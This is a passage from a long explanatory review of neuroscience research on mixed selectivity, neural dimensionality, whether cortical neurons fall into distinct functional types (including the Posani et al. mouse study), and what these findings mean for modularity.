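| Fires for exactly one strawberry | 3 | 16 of 16 | No |
| The same, at half strength | 2.45 | 16 of 16 | Yes |

The neuron that fires for strawberry and strawberry is a middle case. A readout trained with banana-scented companions also works with strawberry-scented ones. But if the readout is trained with strawberry-scented companions and tested with banana-scented ones, one of the two fruits falls exactly on the threshold.

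The trade-off is therefore not strict, because moderate nonlinear mixing can make every rule possible and still let a readout generalise. But neuron 3's signal is weaker, so noise will cause more mistakes with the matching rule.

Fewer dimensions can also help an animal learn from limited experience. Fusi and colleagues imagine two neurons, one for each ear, and a task of judging which ear's sound is louder. A readout trained on six noisy examples may put the boundary between the two answers at the wrong angle. If the brain first reduces the two firing rates to a single number, their difference, the same six examples are enough.

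### Context in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for codes that allow both generalisation and many different divisions. Two monkeys saw one of four abstract pictures on each trial. The correct response was to release a button for two of the pictures and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the pictures. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every picture switched without warning, and so did the rewards for two of them. The monkeys therefore had to track a "context" they couldn't see.

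After a switch, they usually got the first picture wrong. But once they had seen the new rule apply to one or more pictures, they performed above chance on the pictures they had not yet seen in that context.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in anterior cingulate cortex. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. One division corresponds to context, another to reward and another to the monkey's action, but most of the rest have no obvious meaning.

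For each division, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear readout on some conditions and tested it on others, just as the fruit readout was trained with one companion and tested with another. They called a variable "abstract" if the readout did better than it would with the points in random positions. They also measured separability, but as a readout's average accuracy over the 35 divisions, where chance is 0.5.

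Just before a picture appeared, context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract only in the two frontal areas, though a readout could also identify it in the hippocampus. Average accuracy over all the divisions was between 0.70 and 0.75. The researchers compared this with simulated populations in which the eight conditions lay at the corners of a perfect box, the three-variable version of the square. When they adjusted the box to generalise as well as the real neurons, its separability was always lower. The real geometry was more like a distorted box, as in the half-strength example.

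After the picture appeared, separability rose to between 0.88 and 0.89. A readout could still identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal neurons with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on conditions it had not been trained on. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the cells were mixing context and picture nonlinearly, a step the monkey would need to choose a response. The researchers could not test this directly because the monkeys seemed to decide too quickly for the available data.

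The evidence that this geometry affects behaviour is weaker. Before mistakes, the readout's accuracy for context on untrained conditions fell by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each frontal area, all statistically significant drops. Accuracy in ordinary decoding of context fell by a similar amount, between 0.05 and 0.07, but the margins of error were about three times as wide. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results because the drops in ordinary decoding were not significant. Given their similar size, the data don't show that mistakes involved a loss of abstraction rather than a loss of information about context.

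The monkeys had also seen all of these conditions many times, and only the readout had not been trained on them. The study therefore does not show that animals with more abstract codes cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Other experiments suggest that such codes develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned the same task with two sets of colours, blue and green or pink and khaki. Early on, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not reliably predict its preference between pink and khaki (the correlation was −0.15 and not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

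Generalisation can also be reversed, so that a readout trained on one variable is usually wrong about another. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a readout trained to tell whether people's own position on a screen was left or right. It was correct 73% of the time when applied to the position of the prey they had chosen. For the prey they had not chosen, it was correct only 32% of the time, well below chance, which means that the neurons used a similar code with left and right reversed.

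*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity* reports that high-frequency stimulation increased the dimensionality of cortical activity during movement preparation, and that generalisation got worse at the same time. This fits the trade-off between dimensionality and generalisation, though the stimulation could have disturbed each separately.

### Protection against noise

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that mixing helps neurons cope with noise, even when no readout needs it to make a decision. A neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial, so the pattern of activity for one thing can look like the pattern for another. This is less likely if the patterns are far apart, but firing more to separate them uses more energy.

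Johnston and colleagues illustrate the idea with squares and triangles that are red or blue. A pure code needs four neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, and a red square activates two of them. Changing the colour to blue switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance between the two activity patterns is 2. A fully mixed code also needs four neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour, but a red square activates only one. Changing the colour to blue again switches one neuron off and another on. The mixed code therefore separates the red and blue squares by the same distance with half as many active neurons.

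In general, if there are K variables and each neuron responds to a combination of O of them, then

squared distance between the closest patterns / energy used = 2O / K

Here the energy is the sum of the squared firing rates. The ratio rises steadily with the amount of mixing. When Johnston and colleagues gave pure and mixed codes the same energy and added random noise, the pure codes produced several orders of magnitude more errors than the mixed codes in the cases they simulated.

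These savings require more neurons. With three variables of five values each, a pure code needs 15 neurons and a fully mixed one needs 125. With six variables of ten values each, they need 60 and a million. Johnston and colleagues still found that mixed codes did better over a wide range of energy budgets after counting the energy needed to keep the extra neurons alive. The best codes usually mixed some of the variables but not all.

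A fully mixed code makes fewer errors, but they are less predictable. Every pattern is equally far from every other, so when noise causes a mistake, all wrong answers are equally likely. Mistaking a tilt of 90 degrees for 100 matters less than mistaking it for 180, so a code with more frequent but smaller errors can be better for vision. Equal distances also make it harder to generalise, for the same reason as in the fruit example. Making each neuron respond to a range of neighbouring values reduces the problem but uses more energy.

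Johnston and colleagues tested their idea on recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex involved in eye movements. Monkeys judged the category of a moving pattern, and on some trials also made an eye movement unrelated to the judgement. They never had to combine the two to make a decision, yet 31 of the 61 neurons responded to at least one combination of category and eye movement. Testing four combinations per neuron at the 5% level would produce about 11 such neurons by chance.

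This shows that mixing can occur where it doesn't help a readout, but not that it occurs because it protects against noise. Johnston and colleagues note that random connections between neurons produce mixing automatically. Mixing could therefore protect against noise even if that benefit played no part in producing it.

A study of bats is better evidence that animals can switch between mixed and unmixed codes. The cells that represent a bat's head direction mixed angles more when the bat was turning quickly, which left little time to average out noise. On long, straight flights, more of the cells responded to only one angle.

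### The case for compression

Other researchers put more weight on reducing dimensions. Barrett and Miller, in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* (2026), describe the brain as a system that discards detail to compress signals into a smaller number of useful summaries. A snake and a speeding car look and sound different, but the brain could summarize both as "threat", which helps an animal plan what to do.

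Much of their evidence is anatomical. The areas that first receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin have many small cells with relatively few connections. Signals pass from these areas towards limbic cortex, which helps regulate the body and has fewer, larger and more densely connected cells. Barrett and Miller infer that signals lose dimensions along this path. They also cite recordings from monkeys in which signals became more abstract as the dimensionality of the neurons' activity fell.

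Barrett and Miller think compression is only part of the process. Signals also travel from limbic cortex back towards the senses, gaining detail as they go. About 90% of the connections in the first visual area of the cortex carry these signals. Barrett and Miller think the signals are predictions that shape from the start how the brain categorises what comes in.

Earl Miller also helped develop the idea of mixed selectivity, and Barrett and Miller cite it to support their view that a neuron's response depends on its context. So the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. Fusi and colleagues stress high dimensionality, but they also think the brain has to discard irrelevant variables before mixing the rest. A mouse might compress by ignoring the colour of its companion's fur, then mix by combining the smell with the fruit.

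The contrast is sharper in theories of prefrontal cortex. *Neurocomputational Models of Task Representation* (Freund and Braver, 2023) compares random mixed selectivity with an older theory called guided activation, in which prefrontal cells represent goals and steer the rest of the brain towards them. In computer models based on the older theory, prefrontal units represent general rules such as "sort by shape" instead of every pairing of an object with a response. One such model could sort objects it had not seen in training because it had units for shape in general, not for circles in particular, and so left out details that a highly mixed code would keep.

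Barrett and Miller's anatomical argument has a gap, because having fewer cells lowers the maximum dimensionality of their activity but does not show how many dimensions the cells use. A thousand neurons that all respond in the same way use fewer dimensions than ten that respond differently from one another.

### What "high" and "low" dimensional mean

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. In *Dimensionality* (2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich distinguishes three meanings of "dimensionality". The ambient dimensionality is the number of neurons recorded. The embedding dimensionality is the number of straight axes needed to capture their activity. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate the activity on the surface it occupies. Perich compares this to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The crane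 takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any word printed on the paper.

His example from the brain is the grid cells that help rats navigate. Researchers recorded more than 100 of these cells and found that they needed about six straight axes to describe the cells' activity. But the activity lay on the surface of a doughnut shape, where two coordinates specify any position. Depending on the definition, the activity has more than 100 dimensions, about six, or two.

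The same thing happens with separability. Bernardi and colleagues found that a readout could make most of the 35 divisions even when dimensionality, counted as the number of main directions of variation, was low. A readout can do this because it can use a direction that contains little of the variance, as long as there is little noise along it. In the fruit example, neuron 3 added a direction with only 6% of the variance, which was enough for the matching rule.

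*Passing the Message* describes a simulated network of linked groups of model neurons. Dimensionality also failed to predict how well the later groups in this network could do nonlinear computations, though it did predict this for the very first groups. A population's dimensionality alone therefore doesn't show how many kinds of decision it can make.

Perich concludes that the findings of "high" and "low" dimensionality probably don't really conflict. That seems right for studies that used different definitions, but testing Barrett and Miller's claim that dimensionality falls from one area to the next requires the same measure and comparable tasks in each area. The task matters because recordings from motor cortex had more dimensions when animals made a wide range of movements than when they only reached from one point to another.

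## Do cortical neurons fall into distinct types?

Neurons that mix variables may still fall into distinct types. Suppose every cell in a region responds to both the picture on a screen and the current task. The cells might come in three or four kinds, each with its own typical mixture, so that recording thirty of them would give a fair idea of the rest. Neuroscientists call this arrangement categorical. If the mixtures instead vary from cell to cell without forming distinct groups, they call it category-free.

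According to Kaufman and colleagues, if a region has distinct groups of neurons, each group may have its own job, and the cells that receive its signals may always use them in the same way. A category-free population could serve many purposes, depending on how the receiving cells weight its members. They also think these are two ends of a continuum, and that real data may lie in between.

Neuroscientists disagree sharply about whether cortical neurons fall into distinct types. In The Transmitter's news report *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neuroscientist Lorenzo Posani recalls a packed session on the question at a 2023 conference, where he was surprised by how vehement the discussion was.

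### Two parts of the rat brain

Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found distinct groups of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. They recorded from it while the animals made choices based on sensory evidence and on rewards whose size changed between blocks of trials. According to Kaufman and colleagues, Hirokawa's team first showed that the cells' preferences were not spread at random, then sorted the cells into groups, checked that the sorting was stable, and found that each group depended on only a few variables. The groups roughly corresponded to quantities that matter for a decision, such as the rat's confidence or the size of the reward. They also had some connection to anatomy, since the cells that sent signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, came specifically from the group that represented value.

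Raposo and colleagues (2014) found no such groups in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions, and described the population there as category-free.

The two teams used closely related tests, which treat each neuron's preferences as an arrow and check whether the arrows point in similar directions more often than they would by chance. Raposo's team used PAIRS, which compares the data with random arrows that point in every direction equally often. Hirokawa's team used a modified version, ePAIRS, whose random arrows can favour some directions over others. If most cells in a region respond strongly to the picture and weakly to the task, for example, their arrows will bunch along the picture direction even if the cells don't form separate groups. This bunching could produce a false positive in PAIRS, and is less likely to do so in ePAIRS.

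ePAIRS is therefore less likely than PAIRS to detect groups. Each team used the test that made its own conclusion harder to reach, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two regions may differ, or a test may have missed real groups. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose statistical power as the number of variables grows.

A later study of rat orbitofrontal cortex complicates the idea of a "type" further. Hocker and colleagues (2021) gave rats clicks and flashes that indicated how likely a reward was on each side and how large it would be. Like Hirokawa's team, they found clear groups of neurons, but they could decode the stimulus, the choice, the reward and the previous reward from each group alone. Kaufman and colleagues suggest trying the same analysis on Hirokawa's groups, which might also carry more information than their labels imply.

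### How to test for groups

Studies like these are difficult to compare because they use different animals, regions and tasks. Posani, Wang and colleagues, several of them at Columbia University, therefore looked for groups of neurons across the whole cortex of animals doing one task. Their November 2024 preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, describes a test with several steps.

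Researchers first describe each neuron by a profile, a short list of numbers with one for each variable, giving the strength and direction of that variable's effect on the neuron's firing. For the imaginary neurons in the experiment with cats and cars, switching from a car to a cat adds 10 spikes per second to neuron A's rate, and switching task adds nothing, so its profile is (10, 0). Neuron B's is (10, 10) and neuron C's is (10, −10). Each neuron becomes a point on a graph with one axis per variable, and a brain region becomes a cloud of points. Neurons of the same type would form a clump in this cloud.

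The k-means method then sorts the points into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

K-means will divide any cloud into groups, whether or not it has any, so the next step is to score the result. The silhouette score does this for each neuron by comparing two distances:

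silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the neuron's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for a neuron deep inside a compact, isolated group and about 0 for a neuron halfway between two groups. Posani and colleagues tried different numbers of groups and kept the number with the highest average score.

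This score alone can be misleading. Six neurons described by one variable might have the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. These evenly spaced neurons form no distinct groups, but the computer will still put the first three in one group and the last three in another. The neuron at 1 is on average 1.5 from the others in its group and 4 from those in the other group, so it scores 0.63. The neuron at 3, near the border, scores only 0.25.

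| Positions of the six neurons | Real groups? | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | 0.51 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 5, 5.5, 6 | Yes | 0.83 |

A score of 0.51 might look like decent evidence of groups to someone who didn't know that evenly spaced neurons produce it too.

Posani and colleagues therefore compared the real score with scores from random data. For each region, they generated the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud, which has no groups. The artificial cloud had the same average profile as the real one and the same covariance, which describes how widely the neurons differ on each variable and how closely the variables go together. For instance, if cells that prefer pictures on the left also tend to prefer leftward choices, both clouds are stretched diagonally. They sorted and scored the artificial neurons in the same way as the real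 ones, and repeated this many times.

The last step is to calculate a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the real score is above the average random score. If the random scores averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a real score of 0.20 would have a z-score of 3. The researchers also ignored groups that came mostly from a single recording session, since a quirk of one mouse or one electrode could produce them.

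### The mouse recordings

The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that has made its data public. In its task, a mouse sees a picture on the left or right of a screen and gets water if it turns a wheel in the direction that brings the picture to the centre. In some blocks of trials, the picture appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right 80% of the time, so a mouse that keeps track of the block can anticipate where the next picture is likely to be.

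Posani and colleagues used 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. They described each one by its response to eight variables:

- the block
- the side on which the picture appeared
- the picture's contrast
- the mouse's choice
- the outcome
- the speed of the wheel
- the movement of the whiskers
- licking

For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its firing between 0.2 seconds before the picture appeared and 0.8 seconds after. The model gave each variable a curve showing how strongly it affected the neuron at each moment. To avoid fitting noise, they built all the curves from a small set of shapes shared by all the neurons. They then added up each curve over time to get one number per variable.

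On average, the model explained 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing on trials it had not been fitted to. That was about 6 percentage points better than predicting each trial from the neuron's average response in that type of trial. The researchers kept only neurons whose firing the model predicted with at least a minimum accuracy, because cells unrelated to the task might otherwise have dominated the results. They say other thresholds gave similar results.

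### Three regions out of about twenty

The researchers tested only regions with at least 50 neurons left, to avoid errors from small samples. They therefore tested about 20 regions, fewer than the 43 that descriptions of the study usually give. To limit false positives across so many tests, they set a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%.

Three regions passed, all of them places where signals from the senses first reach the cortex: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the part of the primary somatosensory (touch) area that serves the upper limb. The parts of the touch area that serve the lower limb, trunk, nose, mouth and whiskers did not pass, so groups were rare even among primary sensory regions. Posani and colleagues add that the groups they found were not well separated.

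In the dorsal anterior cingulate area, a prefrontal region, sorting the neurons seemed to produce one group related to whisker movement and another related to a combination of the picture's side and the choice. But the random data gave equally good groups, so these apparent types probably came from dividing a single elongated distribution of neurons into pieces.

The researchers then compared each region's z-score with its position in the cortical hierarchy, which other scientists had worked out from the connections between regions. Regions that mostly send connections, such as primary sensory areas, are near the bottom, and regions that mostly receive them are near the top. Grouping tended to be weaker in higher regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63. A correlation of −1 would mean that the z-score fell with every step up the hierarchy, and 0 would mean there was no trend.

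The model behind the eight numbers adds the effects of the variables together, so it can't capture interactions between them. It would give imaginary neuron D, whose preferred picture reverses with the task, a profile of (0, 0). Posani and colleagues also ran the test without this model. They divided trials into 16 conditions, one for each combination of four two-way variables (picture side, contrast, block and whisker movement), and described each neuron by its average firing rate in each condition. This preserves interactions, and the correlation with the hierarchy was almost the same, at −0.62. However, the researchers had already dropped neurons that the additive model predicted poorly, so both analyses probably left out any cell exactly like neuron D.

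### What the groups in sensory cortex have in common

Posani and colleagues found that the groups in the visual area are not sets of cells for different visual properties. They removed one variable at a time and measured how much worse the groups became, which showed which variables the groups depended on. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* can give the opposite impression, because it reports "strong specialists" in primary sensory regions and explains that visual neurons were more likely to respond consistently to particular sensory features.

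| Region | Variables that mattered most to the groups |
|---|---|
| Primary visual | block, whisker movement, contrast, choice |
| Primary auditory | reward, whisker movement |
| Primary somatosensory, upper limb | wheel movement, choice |

Contrast is the only one of the four variables in the visual area that describes the picture. The groups in the auditory area were unrelated to sound, partly because none of the eight variables described a sound. A different experiment might have found other groups there, such as groups for high and low tones.

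These groups are therefore not evidence that each cell in sensory cortex has one simple preference. A type of neuron can have a typical mixture of preferences, as Hocker had already found in the frontal cortex of rats. Conversely, a region without groups can still contain some neurons that respond to only one variable. If its cloud of points is continuous, neurons with every degree of mixing will lie between them.

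Posani and colleagues suggest that neurons in primary sensory regions form groups because the signals that reach them are already grouped, and that later regions blur the groups by mixing several streams of input. This would explain why grouping weakens at higher levels of the hierarchy, but the researchers did not test it by tracing signals from one region to the next.

Posani and colleagues also considered whether the groups might correspond to biological cell types. Neurons differ in shape, chemistry and the genes they use, particularly the inhibitory ones, which dampen the activity of other cells. It is reasonable to expect different types to respond differently. Most regions may have had no groups because a cell's biological type is not directly reflected in its responses to a task, or because the biological types are not sharply separate themselves. Posani and colleagues cite work on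 mouse visual cortex in which the effect of the animal's behavioural state on inhibitory cells varied along a continuous genetic axis. Hirokawa's finding about cells that project to the striatum suggests that biology and response correspond in at least some places.

### Groups that appear when regions are pooled

A region can differ from its neighbours even if its own neurons don't form distinct groups. Suppose that neurons in one region respond mainly to the wheel and neurons in another respond mainly to the block, with a lot of variation in each. Each region's neurons form a single cloud of points on a graph, but plotting both regions together gives two clouds.

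Posani and colleagues tested for this by combining regions that had failed the test on their own into modules, larger sets of linked regions that other researchers had defined by anatomical connections and known functions. Combining the somatomotor regions, which deal with touch and movement, gave a z-score of about 7, and combining a set of regions along the midline gave about 5. Both are strong evidence that the neurons fall into groups. The researchers also found groups when they combined all the cortical regions that had failed the test on their own.

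Neurons pooled across prefrontal regions were no more grouped than random data, and the same was true of neurons pooled across regions on the side of the cortex. So neurons from different prefrontal regions were about as mixed as neurons within a single one, at least in this task.

Pooling also adds neurons, which makes the test more sensitive, so some of the grouping in the larger blocks might reflect sample size. But a larger sample did not produce groups in the prefrontal block. Posani and colleagues also found independent evidence that regions differ in an orderly way. When they averaged the profiles of the neurons in each region, regions with stronger connections to each other had more similar averages (a correlation of 0.45).

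In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a press release about the published study from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of how people vote. Some areas clearly lean one way, but each contains a mixture of opinions. The release also reports that the team could tell from a neuron's responses which block of regions it belonged to "with surprising accuracy". The statistical differences between regions are evidently large enough to be useful, even though the cells in each region don't sort into types.

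Posani and colleagues describe work by Khosla, Kanwisher and others that found a similar pattern in the visual and auditory systems of people and monkeys. The responses of large areas had shared structure, but preliminary results showed none inside the category-selective regions of visual cortex, such as the face area. The human data came from fMRI, which may have been too coarse to detect any.

### Why grouping limits dimensionality

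If 1,000 neurons fall into four perfectly uniform groups, they behave like four large neurons, and the population's activity can vary in at most four directions. If the neurons in each group differ from one another, the limit is higher. Posani and colleagues derived a formula for the highest participation ratio (the measure of how evenly activity spreads over different directions) that a population with groups can have, assuming that the groups' positions are random:

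PRmax = M k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

M is the number of conditions the population distinguishes, k is the number of groups, and σ is the variation within a group. With 16 conditions and four uniform groups, the maximum dimensionality is 64 / 21, or about 3. Raising σ to 1 with the same four groups increases it to 256 / 33, or about 7.8. So a region can have types of neuron and still have fairly high dimensionality if the neurons within each type vary enough.

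To use this formula, the researchers had to find how many of the 16 conditions each region distinguished. They tried to decode every pair of conditions from the region's activity and merged any two they couldn't tell apart, repeating this until all the remaining conditions were distinct. The number left ranged from 5 in the nose region of somatosensory cortex to all 16 in the secondary motor area, and generally rose along the hierarchy. The participation ratio also rose along the hierarchy (correlation 0.75). The formula predicted the measured values well, with a correlation of 0.72 and a slope close to 1, so the predictions were about the right size on average.

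The researchers then measured separability and found that a linear readout could make at least about 90% of the possible two-way divisions in almost every region, from the primary visual area to prefrontal cortex. They counted a division as successful if the readout was right at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers calculated separability only after merging the conditions that a region could not tell apart. A region that distinguishes 5 conditions can therefore score as highly as one that distinguishes 16, although it supports far fewer decisions. High separability means that a region can divide up the information it encodes in almost any way, not that all regions encode equally rich information. In the abstract of a talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) claims maximal separability only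 "when accounting for information that is actually encoded in each area".

*Nature* published the study on 15 July 2026 under the title "Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy", which no longer includes the preprint's phrase "always high-dimensional". The new title fits the preprint's results better, because dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, was clearly lower in primary sensory regions, while separability was high nearly everywhere.

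### Limits of the mouse study

After publication, Stefano Fusi, a senior researcher on the study, described specialised neurons as "the exceptions" and "not the rule". The evidence for this is good for the cortex of mice doing this task, but it is less clear how far it extends.

Posani and colleagues regard the task as the main limitation of their study. It is fairly simple, and the mice had often practised it long past the point of mastery. They also did only one task, so the recordings could not show whether different neurons specialise in different tasks. Experiments with artificial networks suggest that a network may need distinct groups of units for complex tasks but not for simple ones, and the researchers accept that recordings from several tasks might reveal more grouping. Fusi also told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation.

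The result also depends on the choice of variables. The eight variables did not include reward size or confidence, which was important to the groups that Hirokawa's team found. The regions that Posani and colleagues tested included one part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, which did not pass. That does not contradict Hirokawa's result, because separate groups for confidence and reward size could look like a single cloud on a graph with no axis for either. The mouse result agrees more directly with Raposo's finding that parietal cortex has no groups, but the same caution applies.

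Low explained variance is another reason for caution. If the model accounts for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing, other variables may account for some of the rest. Much of the unexplained variation must be random noise, since the researchers were predicting activity in steps of a hundredth of a second on individual trials, but nobody knows how much. Noise also blurs the neurons' profiles, which could make separate clumps merge into one cloud. The random data also came from one particular kind of cloud. A region could differ from that cloud in a way that doesn't raise the silhouette score, so its neurons could fail the test and still have some structure.

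Some researchers would not expect to find groups. Anne Churchland, a co-author of Raposo's study who helped to produce the mouse recordings but did not take part in the analysis, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build, because axons (the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others) don't need such precise targets. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist who was also not involved, pointed to his own team's work on risky choices. His team found that a diverse population of neurons weighs the value of the options, rather than the specialised cluster that many researchers assume.

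Fusi's group is now working with researchers at the California Institute of Technology to find out whether human neurons show the same pattern.

### Why monkeys seemed to show the opposite

Brincat and colleagues (2018) reached conclusions about monkeys that seem to conflict with the mouse results. They recorded from visual, temporal, parietal and frontal cortex while monkeys sorted shapes, directions of motion and colours into categories. Neurons in the visual areas followed the details of what the monkeys saw, neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented the category or the rule, and the areas in between showed a mixture. The researchers concluded that cortex becomes more categorical and lower-dimensional towards the front, whereas Posani and colleagues found that it becomes less categorical and higher-dimensional up the hierarchy.

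Part of this disagreement is only about what "categorical" means. Brincat's team used it to mean that neurons respond similarly to different stimuli from the same category, such as two shades that the monkey has learned to classify as red. Posani's team used it to mean that the neurons themselves fall into groups. Prefrontal cortex could be categorical in the first sense but not the second if its neurons all responded to the learned categories, and each responded to a different mixture of them.

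The disagreement about dimensionality is more substantial, and it most likely arose because the two experiments varied different things. A monkey that sorts many colours into two categories can discard the exact shade once it knows the category. If a region keeps only the category, its activity has two patterns, one per category, which differ along a single direction. Activity in a visual area that still registers every shade can have many more dimensions. So in an experiment with many stimuli and few answers, dimensionality should decrease from sensory areas to the areas that represent the decision.

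The mouse experiment had few stimuli but several kinds of information. Its 16 conditions combined the picture, the block (which the mouse had to remember) and the movement of the mouse's whiskers. A region near the top of the hierarchy has access to all three and can distinguish most of the conditions. Regions with little information about the block or movement can distinguish fewer, so dimensionality should rise along the hierarchy.

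Mouse visual cortex provides some evidence for this explanation. In the mouse study, primary visual cortex had a lower participation ratio than higher regions. But according to Kaufman and colleagues, Stringer and colleagues (2019) found surprisingly high-dimensional activity in mouse visual cortex when they showed mice a large number of natural images. Activity in the same part of the brain can therefore look low- or high-dimensional depending on whether the experimenter varies the task or the picture. Some of the difference could also come from the different meanings of dimensionality that Perich distinguished in The Transmitter.

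Differences between species could also contribute, but they probably don't explain everything, because a study of people found the same direction of change as the mouse study. González-García, Flounders and colleagues (2018), in *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, scanned 19 people while they looked at 33 black-and-white images so degraded that they were hard to recognise. After seeing the original photographs, the participants recognised the degraded versions about twice as often. Dimensionality increased from the early visual areas to the default-mode network, a set of regions on the midline, sides and front of the brain that are far removed from the senses.

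In that experiment, participants had to say whether they could recognise and name each image, so it helped to keep the images distinct rather than sort them into a few categories. That fits the idea that the task determines the direction of the trend. But the study used fMRI, so it can't show whether individual neurons fall into types.

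## Does mixed selectivity count against modules?

Mixed selectivity is direct evidence against modularity in the sense that each neuron has a single function. Modularity can also mean that brain regions are specialised, that mental systems are encapsulated, or that one part can stop working without affecting the others. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and the table lists some of the main findings on both sides.

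| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are specialised | Some prefrontal neurons responded to an abstract decision and to nothing else that researchers tested | Many neurons mix variables, and few regions of mouse cortex have distinct types of neuron |
| Regions are specialised | Stimulating face-selective cortex distorted faces much more than objects | Cortex outside the face area carries information about faces |
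| Systems are encapsulated | The Müller-Lyer illusion survives measuring the lines | Signals about an animal's movements reach its visual cortex |
| Parts are separable | In mice, silencing auditory cortex impairs responses to sounds, and silencing touch areas impairs responses to touch | Silencing premotor cortex impairs both |

Whether a mixed neuron matters to the last three claims depends on what it mixes. A cell that combines colour and shape is compatible with an encapsulated visual system, but one that combines colour with the animal's own movements is harder to reconcile with it, because on most accounts vision and movement belong to different systems.

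Regions can also be specialised even when their neurons are not. In the mouse recordings that Posani and colleagues analysed, most regions had no distinct types of neuron, but average responses still differed between regions.

### Movement signals in visual cortex

Some of the clearest examples of mixing across systems come from the visual cortex of mice. For *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons there at a time while mice behaved spontaneously on a floating ball, usually in the dark. Neuroscientists had proposed that visual cortex is active without visual input because it is noisy, or because it is recalling or anticipating things the animal has seen.

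Stringer and colleagues filmed the mice's faces and found that much of this activity followed sniffing, whisking and other movements. A 16-dimensional summary of the facial movements predicted about 31% of the reliable activity, meaning the part that two separate sets of neurons shared. Running speed, pupil size and whisking alone predicted 17%.

The movement signals continued when the mice saw pictures, and no separate set of cells carried them. Neurons that responded strongly to the pictures were only slightly less likely to follow the animal's movements (correlation −0.18). *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (Musall, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in animals doing a task they knew well, movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially movements that the task did not require.

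Visual cortex may also carry information about what the mouse expects. In the data that Posani and colleagues analysed, the groups of neurons in the primary visual area depended partly on the block, which determined where the next picture was likely to appear. But a neuron that differs between blocks might be responding to what the mouse has recently seen or done, so this evidence is weaker than that for movement.

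The recordings are strong evidence against dedicated circuits, one of the features Fodor attributed to modules. They are weaker evidence against encapsulation, which concerns the information a system uses. An outside signal in the same tissue violates encapsulation only if it changes what the system does.

The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl applied a similar standard to people in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They argued that no experiment had convincingly shown that beliefs or desires change what people see, rather than what they judge or remember.

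The imaginary neurons B and C show how a signal can be present but have no effect. Their rates add up to 50 for a cat and 30 for a car, so a later cell could distinguish the two by whether the total is above 40. Suppose a twitch of the whiskers raises B's rate by 10 and lowers C's by 10. Both neurons now respond to movement, and a researcher could detect the twitch from the difference between their rates. But the total has not changed, so the later cell responds as before.

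If the twitch instead raises both rates by 10, the total for a car becomes 50, and the later cell responds to the car as it would to a cat.

Stringer and colleagues found that movement and pictures mostly changed the population's activity along separate directions, as in the first case. The two overlapped along only one direction, in which the whole population's activity rose or fell together, as in the second. A later area could still discount a uniform rise by comparing cells that prefer cats with cells that prefer cars, because the rise would affect both alike.

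*A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* provides further evidence that the two kinds of signal can coexist. In mice that passively watched pictures, about 47% of visual cortex neurons were active together with fidgets, which are brief, startle-like movements, but the fidgets did not alter the neurons' responses to the pictures. This supports the reply on behalf of encapsulation, though the mice did not report what they saw, so the experiment could not detect a change in perception itself.

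A defender of encapsulation could also say that information about the animal's own movement belongs inside the visual system. The image on the eye shifts both when the world moves and when the animal does, so the system needs to tell the two apart. That is plausible but has the same weakness as the reply that more and more knowledge belongs inside the language module.

Stringer and colleagues argue instead that the brain has to combine what an animal senses, what it is already doing and what it wants, because its best action depends on all three. They think this happens as early as primary sensory cortex. The recordings show that both kinds of information are available to the same neurons, but a later cell that responds only to activity along the picture direction would never combine them.

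### Decoding and use

The same problem arises whenever researchers decode a variable from an area, because the rest of the brain may not use information that a computer can read out.

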